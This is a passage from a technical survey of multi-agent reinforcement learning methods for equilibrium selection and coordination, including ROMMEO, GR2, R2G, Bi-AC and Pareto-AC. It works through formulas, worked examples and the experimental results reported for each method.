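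The agent maximises its reward plus the entropy of its reply, minus the KL divergence between ρ and P, where P(a₋ᵢ | s) is the observed frequency of the partner's actions. Tian and colleagues add this penalty because the partner can't see the agent's reply policy and may learn something quite different from what the agent hopes. With a temperature of 1, the solution is

ρ(a₋ᵢ | s) ∝ P(a₋ᵢ | s) · Σ exp(Q(s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)),

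where the sum runs over the agent's own actions. The forecast thus starts from the partner's past behaviour and shifts towards actions that could lead to a high reward.

Suppose that in the Climb Game, agent 1 has played u3 in 99 per cent of rounds and u1 in 1 per cent. With an exact critic, agent 2's forecast for u1 rises from 1 to 52 per cent, and agent 2 plays u1 about as often. If agent 1 has played u1 in only 0.1 per cent of rounds, the forecast is about 10 per cent, and if it has never played u1, the forecast stays at zero. When both agents forecast this way, each plays u1 more often than the other has so far. This raises the observed frequencies and therefore the next forecasts.

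Optimism depends on the scale of the rewards. If all the rewards were a tenth as large, with the other settings unchanged, a record of 1 per cent would give a forecast of just under 1 per cent, and the agents would have no reason to leave u3.

In Tian and colleagues' experiments on the Climb Game, the tabular version, ROMMEO-Q, reached the best joint action significantly more often than PR2 and several older methods. Each agent's predicted probability that its partner would play u1 and the partner's actual probability of playing it both fell sharply at first, because early attempts at u1 often incurred the −30 penalty. As intended, the predicted probability then rose before the actual one.

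The actor-critic version also reached the high peak in Max of Two Quadratics. PR2-AC did too, confirming the original result, but it needed many more steps. Tian and colleagues report that PR2-AC and the other deterministic methods required careful tuning of the exploration noise or a separate exploration phase. So although PR2 may not need a temperature schedule, it still needs deliberate exploration to find the high peak.

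ROMMEO's convergence theorem requires a symmetric game with one global optimum, though the game may also have worse equilibria. Tian and colleagues note that the theorem proves convergence to the best solution of ROMMEO's own objective. This need not be the best outcome of the game, because reaching that outcome also depends on how the partner learns. They tested only teams in which every agent used ROMMEO.

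### Deeper levels of reasoning

Wen, Yang and Wang developed another extension of PR2, generalised recursive reasoning (GR2). In GR2, a level-0 agent acts without modelling other agents, usually at random. A level-1 agent best-responds to level-0 partners, a level-2 agent to level-1 partners, and so on. In the GR2-L version, an agent assumes that all the others reason exactly one level below it, while in GR2-M it assumes a mixture of all the lower levels.

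Deeper reasoning alone would not solve the Climb Game. Against a random partner, both agents choose u3 at level 1. At level 2, agent 2 switches to u2 because it expects u3 from agent 1, and at level 3 agent 1 switches as well. At all higher levels, they stay at (u2, u2) and earn 7. The agents' reasoning follows the same path as ordinary learners. Wen, Yang and Wang prove more generally that once one level reaches an equilibrium in pure actions, every higher level stays at it.

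Unlike this plain hierarchy, GR2 computes a separate reply to each imagined action, and its response model still follows PR2's formula. So when an agent imagines playing u1, the predicted reply can also be u1. This is possible because GR2 assumes a helpful partner, as PR2 already did with one level of reasoning.

Their main experiment was the Keynes Beauty Contest, in which each player picks a number from 0 to 100 and tries to match p times the average. If p is below 1, the equilibrium is 0, and if it is above 1, the equilibrium is 100. The table shows where the players' guesses settled:

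| Setting | equilibrium | GR2-L, level 1 | GR2-L, level 2 | GR2-L, level 3 | PR2 | MADDPG |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| p = 0.7, 2 players | 0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 4.4 | 10.6 |
| p = 0.7, 10 players | 0 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 9.8 | 18.1 |
| p = 1.1, 10 players | 100 | 92.2 | 94.2 | 99.0 | 64.0 | 68.2 |

Most of GR2's improvement over PR2 appears at level 1. PR2 also uses one level, so the gain probably comes from other differences between the algorithms, such as GR2's stochastic policies. The extra levels help mainly in the last setting. The contest has a single target in each setting, so it measures how closely the learners approach an equilibrium, not whether they choose the better of two equilibria.

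Stag Hunt does offer that choice. Two players earn 4 each if both hunt the stag and 2 each if neither does, while a player who hunts alone earns 1 and leaves the other with 3. GR2 reached the outcome worth 4, but so did PR2 and another method with one level of reasoning. Deeper reasoning only reached it sooner. Stag Hunt is also an easier test than the Climb Game, because both actions earn 2.5 on average against a random partner, so averaging over the partner's actions does not make hunting the stag look worse.

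In a navigation task with two agents and two landmarks, GR2 scored better than the baselines, whether paired with another GR2 agent or with a different learner. Every method did worse with unfamiliar partners, so GR2's deeper reasoning did not remove the dependence on self-play seen in PR2's mixed pairs.

GR2 has a convergence theorem, but it covers only two-player, two-action games with an equilibrium in mixed strategies. It requires that the sum of payoffs on one diagonal of the payoff table, minus the sum on the other, have opposite signs for the two players. With a shared reward, this difference is the same for both players, so the theorem covers no shared-reward game. In the proof, lookahead also follows the opponent's actual payoff, whereas the algorithm infers the opponent's response from the agent's own critic.

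In the Beauty Contest, agents reasoning at levels 1 to 3 converged, but level-4 agents did not. Wen, Yang and Wang attribute this to growing variance, since a level-4 agent applies its approximate response model twice in one chain of reasoning, and the errors accumulate.

*K-Level Policy Gradients for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the recursion to learning steps instead of actions. Each agent computes an update against the others' current policies, then recomputes it from its original parameters against their updated policies. After K rounds, its policy is still only one gradient step from where it began, but the direction of that step accounts for the others' changes. This can keep simultaneous updates consistent with one another, but it is unlikely to lead a team out of the low basin in Max of Two Quadratics, because the others' updated policies are also only one small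 step from where they began.

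## Adding a trained response to a centralised critic: the Recursive Reasoning Graph

PR2 infers the other agents' responses from the learning agent's own critic, so it predicts cooperation even from an adversary. The Recursive Reasoning Graph (R2G), by Ma and colleagues, avoids this by computing each predicted response from the responding agent's critic. This is possible because centralised training gives access to every agent's networks. When R2G updates an actor, it uses the predicted responses in place of the stored partner actions that MADDPG would use.

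### Three networks for each agent

R2G builds on soft actor-critic (SAC), a single-agent method that also rewards a policy for staying random. Agent i has an actor πᵢ(aᵢ | s), the only part it needs after training, and a centralised critic Qᵢ(s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ), which estimates agent i's future reward. Ma and colleagues add a third network, the central actor cᵢ(s, a₋ᵢ), which takes the other agents' actions as input and outputs agent i's best response to them.

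Training lowers a separate loss for each network. For the central actor, the loss is

J(cᵢ) = average of −Qᵢ(s, cᵢ(s, a₋ᵢ), a₋ᵢ),

where s and a₋ᵢ come from the replay buffer. Lowering it means finding the action with the highest Qᵢ for each set of partner actions. The central actor gets no credit for randomness, because it doesn't explore and a best response never needs to be random.

The actor's loss is

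J(πᵢ) = average of [ α log πᵢ(aᵢ | s) − Qᵢ(s, aᵢ, â₋ᵢ) ],

where aᵢ is a new sample from the actor and â₋ᵢ stands for the responses from the others' central actors. The temperature α sets the size of the bonus for randomness.

The critic's loss is the average squared difference between Qᵢ(s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ), with all actions as stored, and the target

y = rᵢ + γ [ Q̄ᵢ(s′, aᵢ′, â₋ᵢ′) − α log πᵢ(aᵢ′ | s′) ],

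where Q̄ᵢ is a slowly changing copy of the critic. Like PR2, R2G therefore assumes favourable responses at later steps too if the agents share a reward.

The graph's nodes are the central actors, which pass their predicted actions to each other as messages. The program computes each prediction once and shares it with all the other agents, so training time still grows with the square of the number of agents, as it does for most methods with centralised critics.

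### One update with two agents

Ma and colleagues' version of Max of Two Quadratics has actions from −1 to 1, with the low peak at (−0.5, −0.5) and the high peak at (0.5, 0.5). Suppose the critics and central actors are already accurate, but both actors still choose actions near 0. An update then goes as follows:

1. The program draws a batch of stored steps from the replay buffer.
2. Each actor proposes an action. Say agent 1 proposes 0.2 and agent 2 proposes −0.1.
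3. Each central actor receives the other agent's proposal. Agent 2's central actor responds to 0.2 with 0.5, and agent 1's responds to −0.1 with −0.5.
4. Agent 1's critic evaluates its proposal together with the predicted response, at (0.2, 0.5), where the reward is 1.0. Agent 2's critic evaluates (−0.5, −0.1), where the reward is −1.4.
5. Each actor follows its critic's slope with respect to its own proposal. Agent 1 moves up towards 0.5, and agent 2 moves down towards −0.5.
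6. Each central actor takes a step towards higher values of its agent's critic, using the other agent's stored actions.
7. The program repeats steps 2 to 4 for the next situation to compute the targets, updates the critics and moves their slow copies.

The −0.5 from agent 1's central actor affects only the evaluation of agent 2's proposal. Agent 1's actor learns from its own proposal of 0.2.

If the critics used the partners' current actions instead, they would evaluate both proposals at (0.2, −0.1). The reward there is −5.8, and the slope would push agent 1's action down, away from the high peak.

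In this sample, R2G pushes the two agents in opposite directions, so the result depends on the average over many samples. Suppose both policies are normal distributions with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.2, and the critics are exact. With the partner's current actions, agent 1's average slope is about −5.1, towards the low peak. With predicted responses, it is about +7.1, towards the high peak, because the predicted response to any proposal above 0.13 is 0.5, and the steep slopes of the high hill outweigh the gentler slopes of the low hill in the average.

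Unlike PR2-AC's deterministic actor, R2G's random actor also tries actions beyond the valley, so the response model itself can reverse its direction. But this works only if the policy stays random enough. If the standard deviation falls below about 0.11 while the actor is still centred on 0, the average slope points down again.

### Why the response is easier to learn than the policy

The central actor is also trained with gradients, so it too could get stuck in a local optimum. Ma and colleagues argue that its task is easier because it sees the partner's action, whereas an ordinary actor must find one policy for all the actions its partner might take.

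The central actor makes a large difference in Max of Two Quadratics. If the partner plays 0.5, agent 1's reward has a peak of 10 at 0.5 and another of −8.9 at −0.5, and the point dividing them is close to 0, at 0.04. A central actor that starts near 0 and varies its output slightly can therefore find the higher peak. An ordinary actor whose partner plays 0 has no high peak to find. Ma and colleagues plotted the central actors' outputs against their inputs after training and found that the actors had learned the right responses.

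The central actor still needs data, because it can't recommend an action whose reward the critic hasn't learned. The buffer must contain partner actions near 0.5, and the critic must have been trained on rewards near the high peak. In this game, random play provides both fairly quickly.

### Results on the two small games

Ma and colleagues trained seven methods on Max of Two Quadratics for 1,000 rounds of 100 exploration steps each. R2G and PR2 reached the high peak. The other five went to the low one:

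- SAC, with each agent learning independently
- PPO (proximal policy optimisation), another single-agent method, also with independent agents
- COMA, which Ma and colleagues adapted to continuous actions
- MADDPG
- MASAC, a multi-agent version of SAC whose centralised critic uses the partners' current actions.

The comparison with MASAC is the most informative because MASAC is R2G without the predicted responses, with the same critic, the same bonus for randomness and the same kind of actor. The responses enter both the actor's loss and the critic's target, but in a game with one state, they add the same amount to the target for every joint action. The difference in results therefore comes from the change in the actor's loss. This is stronger evidence for predicting responses than PR2's original experiment, which did not include such a close comparison. However, Ma and colleagues show the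 outcomes only as learning curves, without a success rate over repeated runs.

In the other small game, Zero Sum, agent 1 earns 100 times the product of the two actions and agent 2 loses the same amount, so the best choice against a self-interested response is 0. Agent 2's central actor predicts such a response because it follows agent 2's critic, and the R2G agents settled at (0, 0) after exploring briefly. PPO, COMA and MASAC kept oscillating because each agent responded to the other's latest action. SAC, MADDPG and PR2 behaved erratically. Ma and colleagues attribute PR2's behaviour to its assumption of a cooperative partner.

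Using each agent's own critic doesn't guarantee an equilibrium when the rewards differ. One counterexample is the two-action game in which Wen and colleagues tested PR2-Q, where the only equilibrium has both players choosing each action half the time. With exact critics and little bonus for randomness, R2G's rule would value each player's first action at 0 and second at 2. Both would choose their second action, although player 1 could then gain by switching. R2G's rule assumes that the opponent responds to each sampled action, so it can't represent the benefit of being unpredictable. The equilibrium at (0, 0) in the Zero Sum game doesn't require unpredictability.

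### Larger tasks

In cooperative navigation, where three agents have to cover three landmarks, Ma and colleagues trained each method with five random seeds and evaluated every run on 1,000 episodes. R2G and PR2 scored best, and independent SAC did much worse than the rest. Ma and colleagues attribute the lead to the need to spread out, since an agent has a reason to approach one landmark only if it expects the others to cover the rest. They report scores scaled between the lowest and highest results, which shows the ranking but not the absolute size of the gaps.

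In the competitive particle tasks, agents trained with different methods played against the same opponents. For example, the R2G predators and a baseline's predators each faced the same prey, and then the roles were swapped. This is fairer than comparing rewards within separately trained groups, where a high score may only mean that the opponent is weak. R2G won most of these comparisons in physical deception, keep-away and predator-prey, but lost some narrowly. In physical deception, its advantage was clearest for the two agents that have to work together to mislead the adversary.

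RoboSumo is a set of simulated wrestling matches in which two robots try to push each other off a platform. Each robot has 8 to 16 action dimensions, compared with one in the small games. For each method, Ma and colleagues took the better of the two trained agents and tested it against the same opponents. R2G did better than every baseline with the Ant and Bug robots, but worse than MADDPG and PR2 with Spider, probably because just learning to move that robot was already difficult.

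These contests show that the method can handle harder control problems and opposed interests, but they don't test whether a team can leave a poor joint outcome for a better one, because the robots have no common reward to improve.

### Why a second level of reasoning did worse

The update above uses one level of recursion. R2G can also feed the predicted actions back into the central actors. At level k, each central actor responds to the others' actions from level k − 1:

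âᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ = cᵢ(s, â₋ᵢ⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾), with âᵢ⁽⁰⁾ sampled from the ordinary actor.

Ma and colleagues compared levels 0, 1 and 2, where level 0 is MASAC. In cooperative navigation, level 1 did slightly better than level 0, which did slightly better than level 2. In the competitive particle tasks, levels 0 and 1 generally did better than level 2, but no level was best in all of them. Predicting responses therefore helped only a little outside the game designed to require it.

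Ma and colleagues suspect that further levels add variance because each one builds on randomly sampled actions. There is also a more basic problem. At level 2 in a two-agent game, the prediction for agent 2 is

â₂⁽²⁾ = c₂(s, c₁(s, a₂)),

where a₂ is agent 2's own proposal. Agent 1's proposal no longer appears in it. In the example above, agent 2's −0.1 leads to a response of −0.5 from agent 1, and then to −0.5 from agent 2. The critic would evaluate agent 1's 0.2 against −0.5, and would do the same for any other action agent 1 proposed. With two agents, every even level has this problem, so level 2 is no longer a response model.

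With three agents, as in cooperative navigation, agent 2's second response still depends on agent 1's proposal, but only through agent 3's first response. This link is much weaker than a direct response to agent 1, which may be why level 2 fell behind even MASAC.

In *Optimizing Multi-Agent Coordination via Hierarchical Graph Probabilistic Recursive Reasoning*, Cohen and Agmon (2022) prove that level 3 is optimal in their model, which seems to conflict with this result. By "optimal" they mean that it brings the greatest improvement between two successive levels, and their agents respond to a mixture of all lower levels, whereas R2G uses only the level directly below. The theorem therefore doesn't predict how R2G should behave at higher levels.

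### What the convergence proof covers

Ma and colleagues prove that the critic's repeated updates converge in cooperative games at level 1. They assume that the central actors give exact best responses. Because the agents share a reward, all their critics then have the same values, and the update for agent i becomes

new Q(s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) = r + γ · average of [ max over a₋ᵢ′ of Q(s′, aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ′) − α log πᵢ(aᵢ′ | s′) ].

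The average is over the next situation s′ and agent i's next action, drawn from its policy. As in PR2's proof, the values converge because each update multiplies the largest difference between two versions of Q by at most γ. Here a maximum over the partners' actions replaces the log-sum.

Unlike PR2's theorem, this one doesn't require a single equilibrium, so it covers Max of Two Quadratics. But it only proves that the critic's values converge when agent i's policy πᵢ is held fixed. If agent 1 always plays −0.5, the critic still converges and correctly values the high peak ten points above the low one, but the proof doesn't show that agent 1 will move there. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that the actors reach the global optimum. It also assumes, without proving, that the central actors find best responses.

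Ma and colleagues acknowledge that two agents can head for different, equally good optima even with perfect critics and central actors. With more than two agents, each central actor also responds to the remaining agents' current proposals, so it may fail to predict a coordinated move by the whole team.

### Following the response through the gradient

In R2G, a small change in agent 1's proposal has two effects. It changes the value directly, and it may change agent 2's predicted response. By the chain rule, the full slope for agent 1 is

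dQ₁/da₁ = ∂Q₁/∂a₁ + ∂Q₁/∂a₂ · dâ₂/da₁.

The last term adds the effect of agent 2's reaction to agent 1's gradient. Ma and colleagues don't specify whether their update includes it, but for teams this hardly matters once the central actors are accurate. With a shared reward and smooth values, agent 2's best response lies where ∂Q/∂a₂ is zero (or at the edge of its range, where small changes in a₁ usually don't move it), so the last term is zero.

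When rewards differ, the term can change the outcome. Suppose two firms choose how much to produce, the price is 12 minus their total output, and each firm earns its output times the price. If firm 1 makes a₁ units, firm 2's best response is (12 − a₁)/2. If firm 1 ignores how its output changes that response, the slope of its earnings reaches zero at 4 units, where both firms earn 16. If it uses the full slope, which includes that effect, it produces 6, firm 2 cuts back to 3, and firm 1 earns 18. But if both firms use the full slope, each produces 6, the price falls to zero, and neither firm earns anything.

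In a Stackelberg equilibrium, the firm that moves first, called the leader, chooses its action expecting the other firm, the follower, to best-respond. *Rethinking Priority Scheduling for Sequential Multi-Agent Decision Making in Stackelberg Games* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the same slope for a chain of agents, where each agent allows for the reactions of everyone after it. In R2G, every agent learns as if it were the leader, which is harmless in a team with a single best outcome but can go wrong otherwise.

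### One leader and one follower

An older method than R2G gives the two agents different roles. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Bi-level Actor-Critic for Multi-agent Coordination*, introduced Bi-AC, in which only the follower has an actor, π₂(s, a₁), and it takes the leader's action as input. The leader learns action values without an actor. One update has four steps:

1. For the next situation, the program runs through the leader's actions, obtains the follower's reply to each and picks the leader's action with the highest Q₁.
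2. It takes the follower's reply to that action as the other half of the next joint action.
3. Both critics move towards their own reward plus γ times their own value of this joint action.
4. The follower's actor shifts towards replies with a high Q₂.

The follower's policy therefore serves as the response model. After training, both agents keep copies of the leader's critic and the follower's actor. Each agent computes the leader's action and the follower's reply, then takes its own action, so the two can still act simultaneously. The prediction matches the follower's real behaviour as long as both agents see the same state. If they see different things, Zhang and colleagues train two further actors, each using only its own agent's observations.

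In a game with a shared reward, a Stackelberg equilibrium is always the best joint action. Zhang and colleagues tested whether Bi-AC finds it in a game they call Escape:

| | follower: X | follower: Y | follower: Z |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **leader: A** | 15 | 10 | 0 |
| **leader: B** | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| **leader: C** | 0 | 0 | 30 |

Over 100 runs, Bi-AC reached (C, Z) in 90 per cent, compared with 56 per cent for MADDPG and 37 per cent for independent Q-learners with neural networks. Zhang and colleagues attribute Bi-AC's failures to errors in its neural networks, and they tested this by running a version that used tables instead.

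Escape is much easier than the Climb Game, however. Against a random partner, C earns 10 on average, A 8.3 and B 6.7, so ordinary averaging also favours the best action. Agents mainly miss it when their partner has already settled on X or Y. Two baselines that give more weight to good outcomes never converged to (C, Z), even though each run began with 1,000 random steps, enough to try it about 110 times. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these methods' lower bias made an isolated optimum harder to reach, but poor settings could also explain the failure.

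A second game, Maintain, has different rewards for the two agents. At (A, X), the leader earns 20 and the follower 15. The leader could earn 30 by switching to B if the follower stayed at X, so (A, X) is not an ordinary equilibrium. But the follower's best reply to B is Y, which would leave the leader with 10. Bi-AC reached (A, X) in every run, and the other methods never did. Bi-AC can stay there because the leader's update takes the follower's reply into account.

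Zhang and colleagues also simulated a car joining a motorway, with the car on the main lane as leader. A car earned 50 for passing first and 10 for passing second, and each lost 10 in a crash. The main-lane car went first 72 per cent of the time under Bi-AC and 38 per cent under MADDPG. Judging from the remaining figures, the cars crashed in about 2.6 per cent of cases under Bi-AC and 2.3 per cent under MADDPG. Assigning a leader therefore changed which car went first but did not make merging safer.

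Bi-AC's convergence proof has a similar limit to R2G's. It assumes that, at every stage of learning, some joint action gives both agents their highest value, and that the algorithm picks this action. The proof therefore shows that the values converge if the algorithm picks the best outcome, but not that it will pick it. Zhang and colleagues call the assumption strong and note that it may fail from the start of training. According to *Finite-Time Analysis of Q-Value Iteration for General-Sum Stackelberg Games* (2026), earlier theory for leader-follower learning guarantees only local convergence and depends on strong assumptions, such as a follower that cares only about its immediate reward.

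### Backpropagation Through Agents

*Backpropagation Through Agents* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) has the agents act in sequence, so that each one sees the actions of those before it and can respond in the same step. In the Climb Game, once the second agent has learned to answer u1 with u1, the first agent receives a reward of 11 whenever it tries u1. The agents have to share their actions during execution, so they no longer act on their observations alone.

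The method adds a "peer learning" term to each agent's gradient. This term measures how a small change in the agent's action would change the later agents' action probabilities, weighted by the resulting reward. To compute it, the method writes the sampled action as a smooth function of the policy's parameters and random noise, so that derivatives can pass back from later agents to earlier ones, as they pass back through the layers of a neural network during training.

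Adding this term to the ordinary policy gradient counts the later agents' reactions twice, although Li and colleagues present the sum as the gradient of the team's expected reward. The ordinary gradient weights each action by the reward that followed it, and that reward already reflects how the later agents reacted. Suppose agent 1 draws its action from a normal distribution centred on θ, agent 2 draws its action from a normal distribution centred on agent 1's action, and the reward is agent 2's action. The expected reward is θ, so its gradient with respect to θ is 1. The ordinary term alone gives 1, and the peer term adds another 1, for a total of 2.

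This error may do little harm in a team. If the later agents already respond as well as possible, small changes in their responses no longer affect the reward, and the peer term vanishes. Until then, the term pushes the earlier agents more strongly towards actions that improve the later agents' responses. This extra push might speed up coordination, but it changes the objective rather than restoring a missing part of the gradient.

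Li and colleagues combined the method with PPO and tested it on the Climb Game and on a penalty game with losses of 100. Over five seeds, it was the only method in the main comparison to reach the best outcome in both. ARMAPPO, a version in which the agents also act in sequence but no gradient passes back, got stuck. However, ARMAPPO also found the best outcome when Li and colleagues converted the earlier agents' actions into longer vectors before passing them on. In these games, then, it was enough for the later agent to take proper account of the earlier action, so the main comparison is not clear support for the peer term.

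The peer term looks more useful in larger tasks. When several agents each controlled part of a simulated robot, the term's advantage grew with the number of agents. With six agents controlling one joint each, the full method learned to run, while ARMAPPO's reward fell below zero. Li and colleagues don't report whether longer action vectors would have helped ARMAPPO there too.

### Does it matter who moves first?

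Acting in sequence raises the question of the order. Liu, Zhang and colleagues illustrate it with a game in which each player picks one of two actions:

| | player 2: first action | player 2: second action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **player 1: first action** | 40, 40 | 0, 0 |
| **player 1: second action** | 80, 0 | 20, 20 |

If player 1 leads, both players earn 40. If player 2 leads, both earn 20, because player 2 avoids its first action. Player 1 would respond to that action with its own second action and earn 80.

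They argue that changing the order in which agents choose their actions generally changes the equilibrium, because an equilibrium under both orders would have to satisfy twice as many equations as there are unknowns. Shared-reward games are an exception, since the best joint action satisfies both sets of equations. If the followers respond perfectly, whichever agent leads will choose its part of that joint action.

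Yet the order made a large difference in their experiments, which used simulated robots with a shared reward. On a running robot, an existing method achieved a reward of about 1,200 with one order, far less than with others. This is probably because the agents had not learned accurate responses, so some orders were easier to learn than others. Liu, Zhang and colleagues therefore trained a further policy to choose the order as the situation changes. Across four robot tasks, their method achieved about 5 to 31 per cent more reward than HAPPO, the best baseline, in which the agents act simultaneously.

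### Responding to a whole policy

*Best Response Shaping* (2024) predicts the best response to an agent's whole policy instead of to a single action. It trains an opponent, called the detective, to approximate that response by querying the agent's policy. The agent then updates its policy by differentiating through the detective's response. The aim is an agent that retaliates against defection, so that a rational opponent has a reason to cooperate. The method also uses self-play to encourage the agent to explore cooperative policies.

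Other methods try to influence how the partners learn. Duque and colleagues, whose work *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) summarises, do this by changing the advantage, which measures how much better an action is than the policy's average:

A*ᵢ(t) = Aᵢ(t) + βγ · Σ over j ≠ i of [ Σ over k < t of γᵗ⁻ᵏ Aᵢ(k) ] · Aⱼ(t).

The added term rewards agent i for actions that benefit agent j if agent i has done well in the steps so far. This can encourage cooperation between agents with different rewards. In a team, however, Aⱼ and Aᵢ are the same, so the term only rescales an advantage the agent already has. In a one-step game like the Climb Game, there are no earlier steps, so the term is zero and the method wouldn't help.

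All of these methods need some access to how the other agents respond, which becomes harder to get as the agents grow larger. *CoNav-UAV* (2026) describes an aerial navigation system in which a vision-language model leads and a large model that controls movement follows. Existing leader-follower methods require derivatives of the follower's objective, knowledge of its goals, direct access to its best response or a simple linear model. None of these was available, so the system alternates between the two models, fitting the follower to the current leader's instructions.

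## Assuming the most favourable response

An agent that can't find out how its partners respond can assume that they will do whatever is best for the team. It then needs no model of their responses, only a critic it can use to find the highest value among the joint actions that include its own action. Littman's friend rule made this assumption in small games. *Pareto Actor-Critic for Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Christianos, Papoudakis and Albrecht, 2022) built it into Pareto-AC, an actor-critic method for larger games.

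When agents share a reward, the best outcome for one is the best for all. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) notes that the remaining difficulty is getting separate agents to select the same optimum.

### Games without conflict

Pareto-AC also works when rewards differ, provided that the game is a no-conflict game. In such a game, the same joint policies give every agent its highest expected return:

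arg max over π of Gᵢ(π) = arg max over π of Gⱼ(π), for all agents i and j,

where Gᵢ(π) is agent i's expected return under the joint policy π. Christianos and colleagues' example is the Stag Hunt from the GR2 experiments, except that a player who hunts alone earns 0 instead of 1, while the other still earns 3. Both players like the joint hunt, worth 4 each, best.

A joint policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy gives one agent more without giving another less. Suppose π* gives every agent its highest possible return. No agent can gain by deviating from it, so it is an equilibrium. A policy that gives any agent less than π* can't be Pareto-optimal, because switching to π* would help that agent and hurt nobody. The Pareto-optimal policies are therefore exactly those that all agents prefer, and an agent that looks for its own best outcome is also looking for the best outcome for everyone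 else.

Against a random partner, hunting the stag earns 2 on average and not hunting earns 2.5, so agents that average over their partner's behaviour tend to settle on neither hunting, which earns each of them 2. If each agent instead assumes the most favourable partner, hunting is worth 4 and not hunting is worth 3. Because the players get different rewards when only one of them hunts, the problem can arise with two actions per agent, whereas a shared-reward game needs three.

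The assumption fails in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player's favourite outcome is to defect against a cooperator. To choose an equilibrium in games with such conflicts, *Phi-Actor-Critic* (2026) maximises the sum of all agents' values while limiting each agent's regret, the amount it could gain by deviating. Setting these limits separately discourages solutions in which one agent makes most of the sacrifice.

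### How Pareto-AC learns

Each agent has an actor that uses only its own observations and a centralised critic Qᵢ(s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) over joint actions. One round of training has four steps:

1. The agents play in ten copies of the environment, each sampling actions from its own policy.
2. For each of agent i's actions aᵢ, the program runs through every combination of the others' actions and picks the one with the highest Qᵢ. Call it a₋ᵢ⁺.
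3. The critic moves its value for the joint action that the agents really took towards rᵢ + γ · max over a₋ᵢ′ of Qᵢ(s′, aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ′), where aᵢ′ comes from agent i's policy.
4. The actor shifts its parameters in proportion to [Qᵢ(s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ⁺) − Vᵢ(s)] · ∇ log πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ). A separate network estimates Vᵢ(s), which reduces the noise in the update.

In practice, the critic's target adds up several real rewards before it applies the maximum, which limits overestimation.

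Littman's rule also takes the maximum over the agent's own next action. Pareto-AC draws that action from the agent's policy, so its critic accounts for the agent's own exploration but not its partners'. Pareto-AC uses a direct search instead of R2G's trained central actor, which is possible because the actions come from a short list.

A partner's exploration only gives the critic more data and doesn't lower the best-response value of an action like u1 in the Climb Game. Christianos and colleagues took advantage of this in the matrix games by starting the bonus for randomness at 4 or 20, which kept the policies close to random, and then reducing it to 0.1.

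They also adapt a single-agent theorem, which guarantees that each update raises the agent's value in every state if the policy is a table and the learning steps are small. But that value assumes perfectly helpful partners, and the reward the agent actually receives can fall in the meantime.

### The cost of the search

With n agents and k actions each, step 2 compares kⁿ⁻¹ combinations of the other agents' actions for every agent and every state. That is three combinations in the two-agent Climb Game, but 262,144 with ten agents and four actions each. Christianos and colleagues keep the network small by feeding the other agents' actions into the critic as inputs. They also evaluate all the combinations in parallel, which saves time but doesn't reduce how many there are.

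For larger teams, they replace the critic with a deep coordination graph, an existing design that splits the team's value into terms for single agents and for pairs:

Q(s, a) = Σ Qᵢ(s, aᵢ) + Σ Qᵢⱼ(s, aᵢ, aⱼ).

PACDCG represents the agents as nodes of a graph, and each edge holds the values for one pair. It estimates the best joint action by passing messages along the edges for a fixed number of rounds. Ten agents with four actions each have 45 pairs, so the graph holds 760 values in each state, instead of about a million if every joint action had its own value. This version requires a shared reward.

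A pairwise critic can represent the two-agent Climb Game exactly, but not the three-agent version. In the three-agent game, the team earns 11 if all three play u1 and 7 if all three play u2, while most joint actions in which exactly two agents play u1 earn −30. A pairwise critic fitted to all 27 rewards by least squares, with equal weight on each, values three u1s at about −9 and three u2s at about 11. Even an exhaustive search over its values would therefore select the wrong joint action. PACDCG did settle on a worse equilibrium in this game, which Christianos and colleagues attribute to the pairwise critic.

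### What Pareto-AC achieved

The matrix games were the two versions of the Climb Game and the penalty game with a penalty of −100. The table shows which methods reached the best outcome:

| Method | Climb Game, 2 agents | Climb Game, 3 agents | penalty game |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pareto-AC | yes | yes | yes |
| PACDCG | yes | no | yes |
| Friend Q-learning with neural networks | yes | yes | no |
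| QPLEX | yes | no | yes |
| MAPPO and MAA2C | no | no | yes |

QPLEX is related to QMIX but can represent more kinds of joint value function. MAPPO applies PPO to teams, and MAA2C is a plain actor-critic method. Both have a centralised critic that estimates V(s) without taking the current actions as input.

In the penalty game, friend Q-learners sometimes failed to coordinate on one of the two equally good joint actions, as one would expect from Shoham and colleagues' objection to the friend rule. It is less clear why Pareto-AC succeeded. An exact critic would give each agent's two good actions the same value, so the actor's update would not steer the agents towards the same joint action. If each agent independently picked one of its two good actions at random, they would match in all five runs only about 3 per cent of the time, although picking the best of many settings makes such luck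 more likely.

Errors in the critics probably break the tie. Both agents' critics learn from the same recent games, so if the agents happen to play one of the good joint actions more often, that action's estimate may rise first in both critics. Friend Q-learning trains on a replay buffer, which would keep the two estimates closer together.

Two larger tasks were grid worlds with a penalty for acting alone. In Boulder Push, two agents earn 0.1 each time they push a boulder together and lose 0.1 if one tries to push it alone. Pareto-AC achieved the highest returns, but its returns were negative for the first half of training. Christianos and colleagues take this as evidence that Pareto-AC keeps exploring promising joint actions despite the penalties. PACDCG's returns ended only slightly above zero.

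In the other task, Level-Based Foraging, agents earn 1 for collecting food together and lose 0.6 for a failed attempt. An agent that averages over its partner's behaviour should try only if the partner helps more than 37.5 per cent of the time, but a partner choosing at random among five actions helps only 20 per cent of the time. With two agents, only Pareto-AC and PACDCG scored well above zero. With three, Pareto-AC came close to the maximum of 1, while PACDCG and MAPPO reached about 0.6, apparently because they failed when the food required all three agents.

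Christianos and colleagues also tested all 21 structurally different no-conflict games with two players and two actions. Pareto-AC and friend Q-learning solved every game in all five runs, while MAA2C and independent Q-learning failed at least one run in three of the games. Fifteen of the games have only one equilibrium, so they don't test how well an algorithm chooses between equilibria. PACDCG also learned two StarCraft battles with seven and nine agents, but other algorithms could solve these too, so the results show only that PACDCG can handle larger teams.

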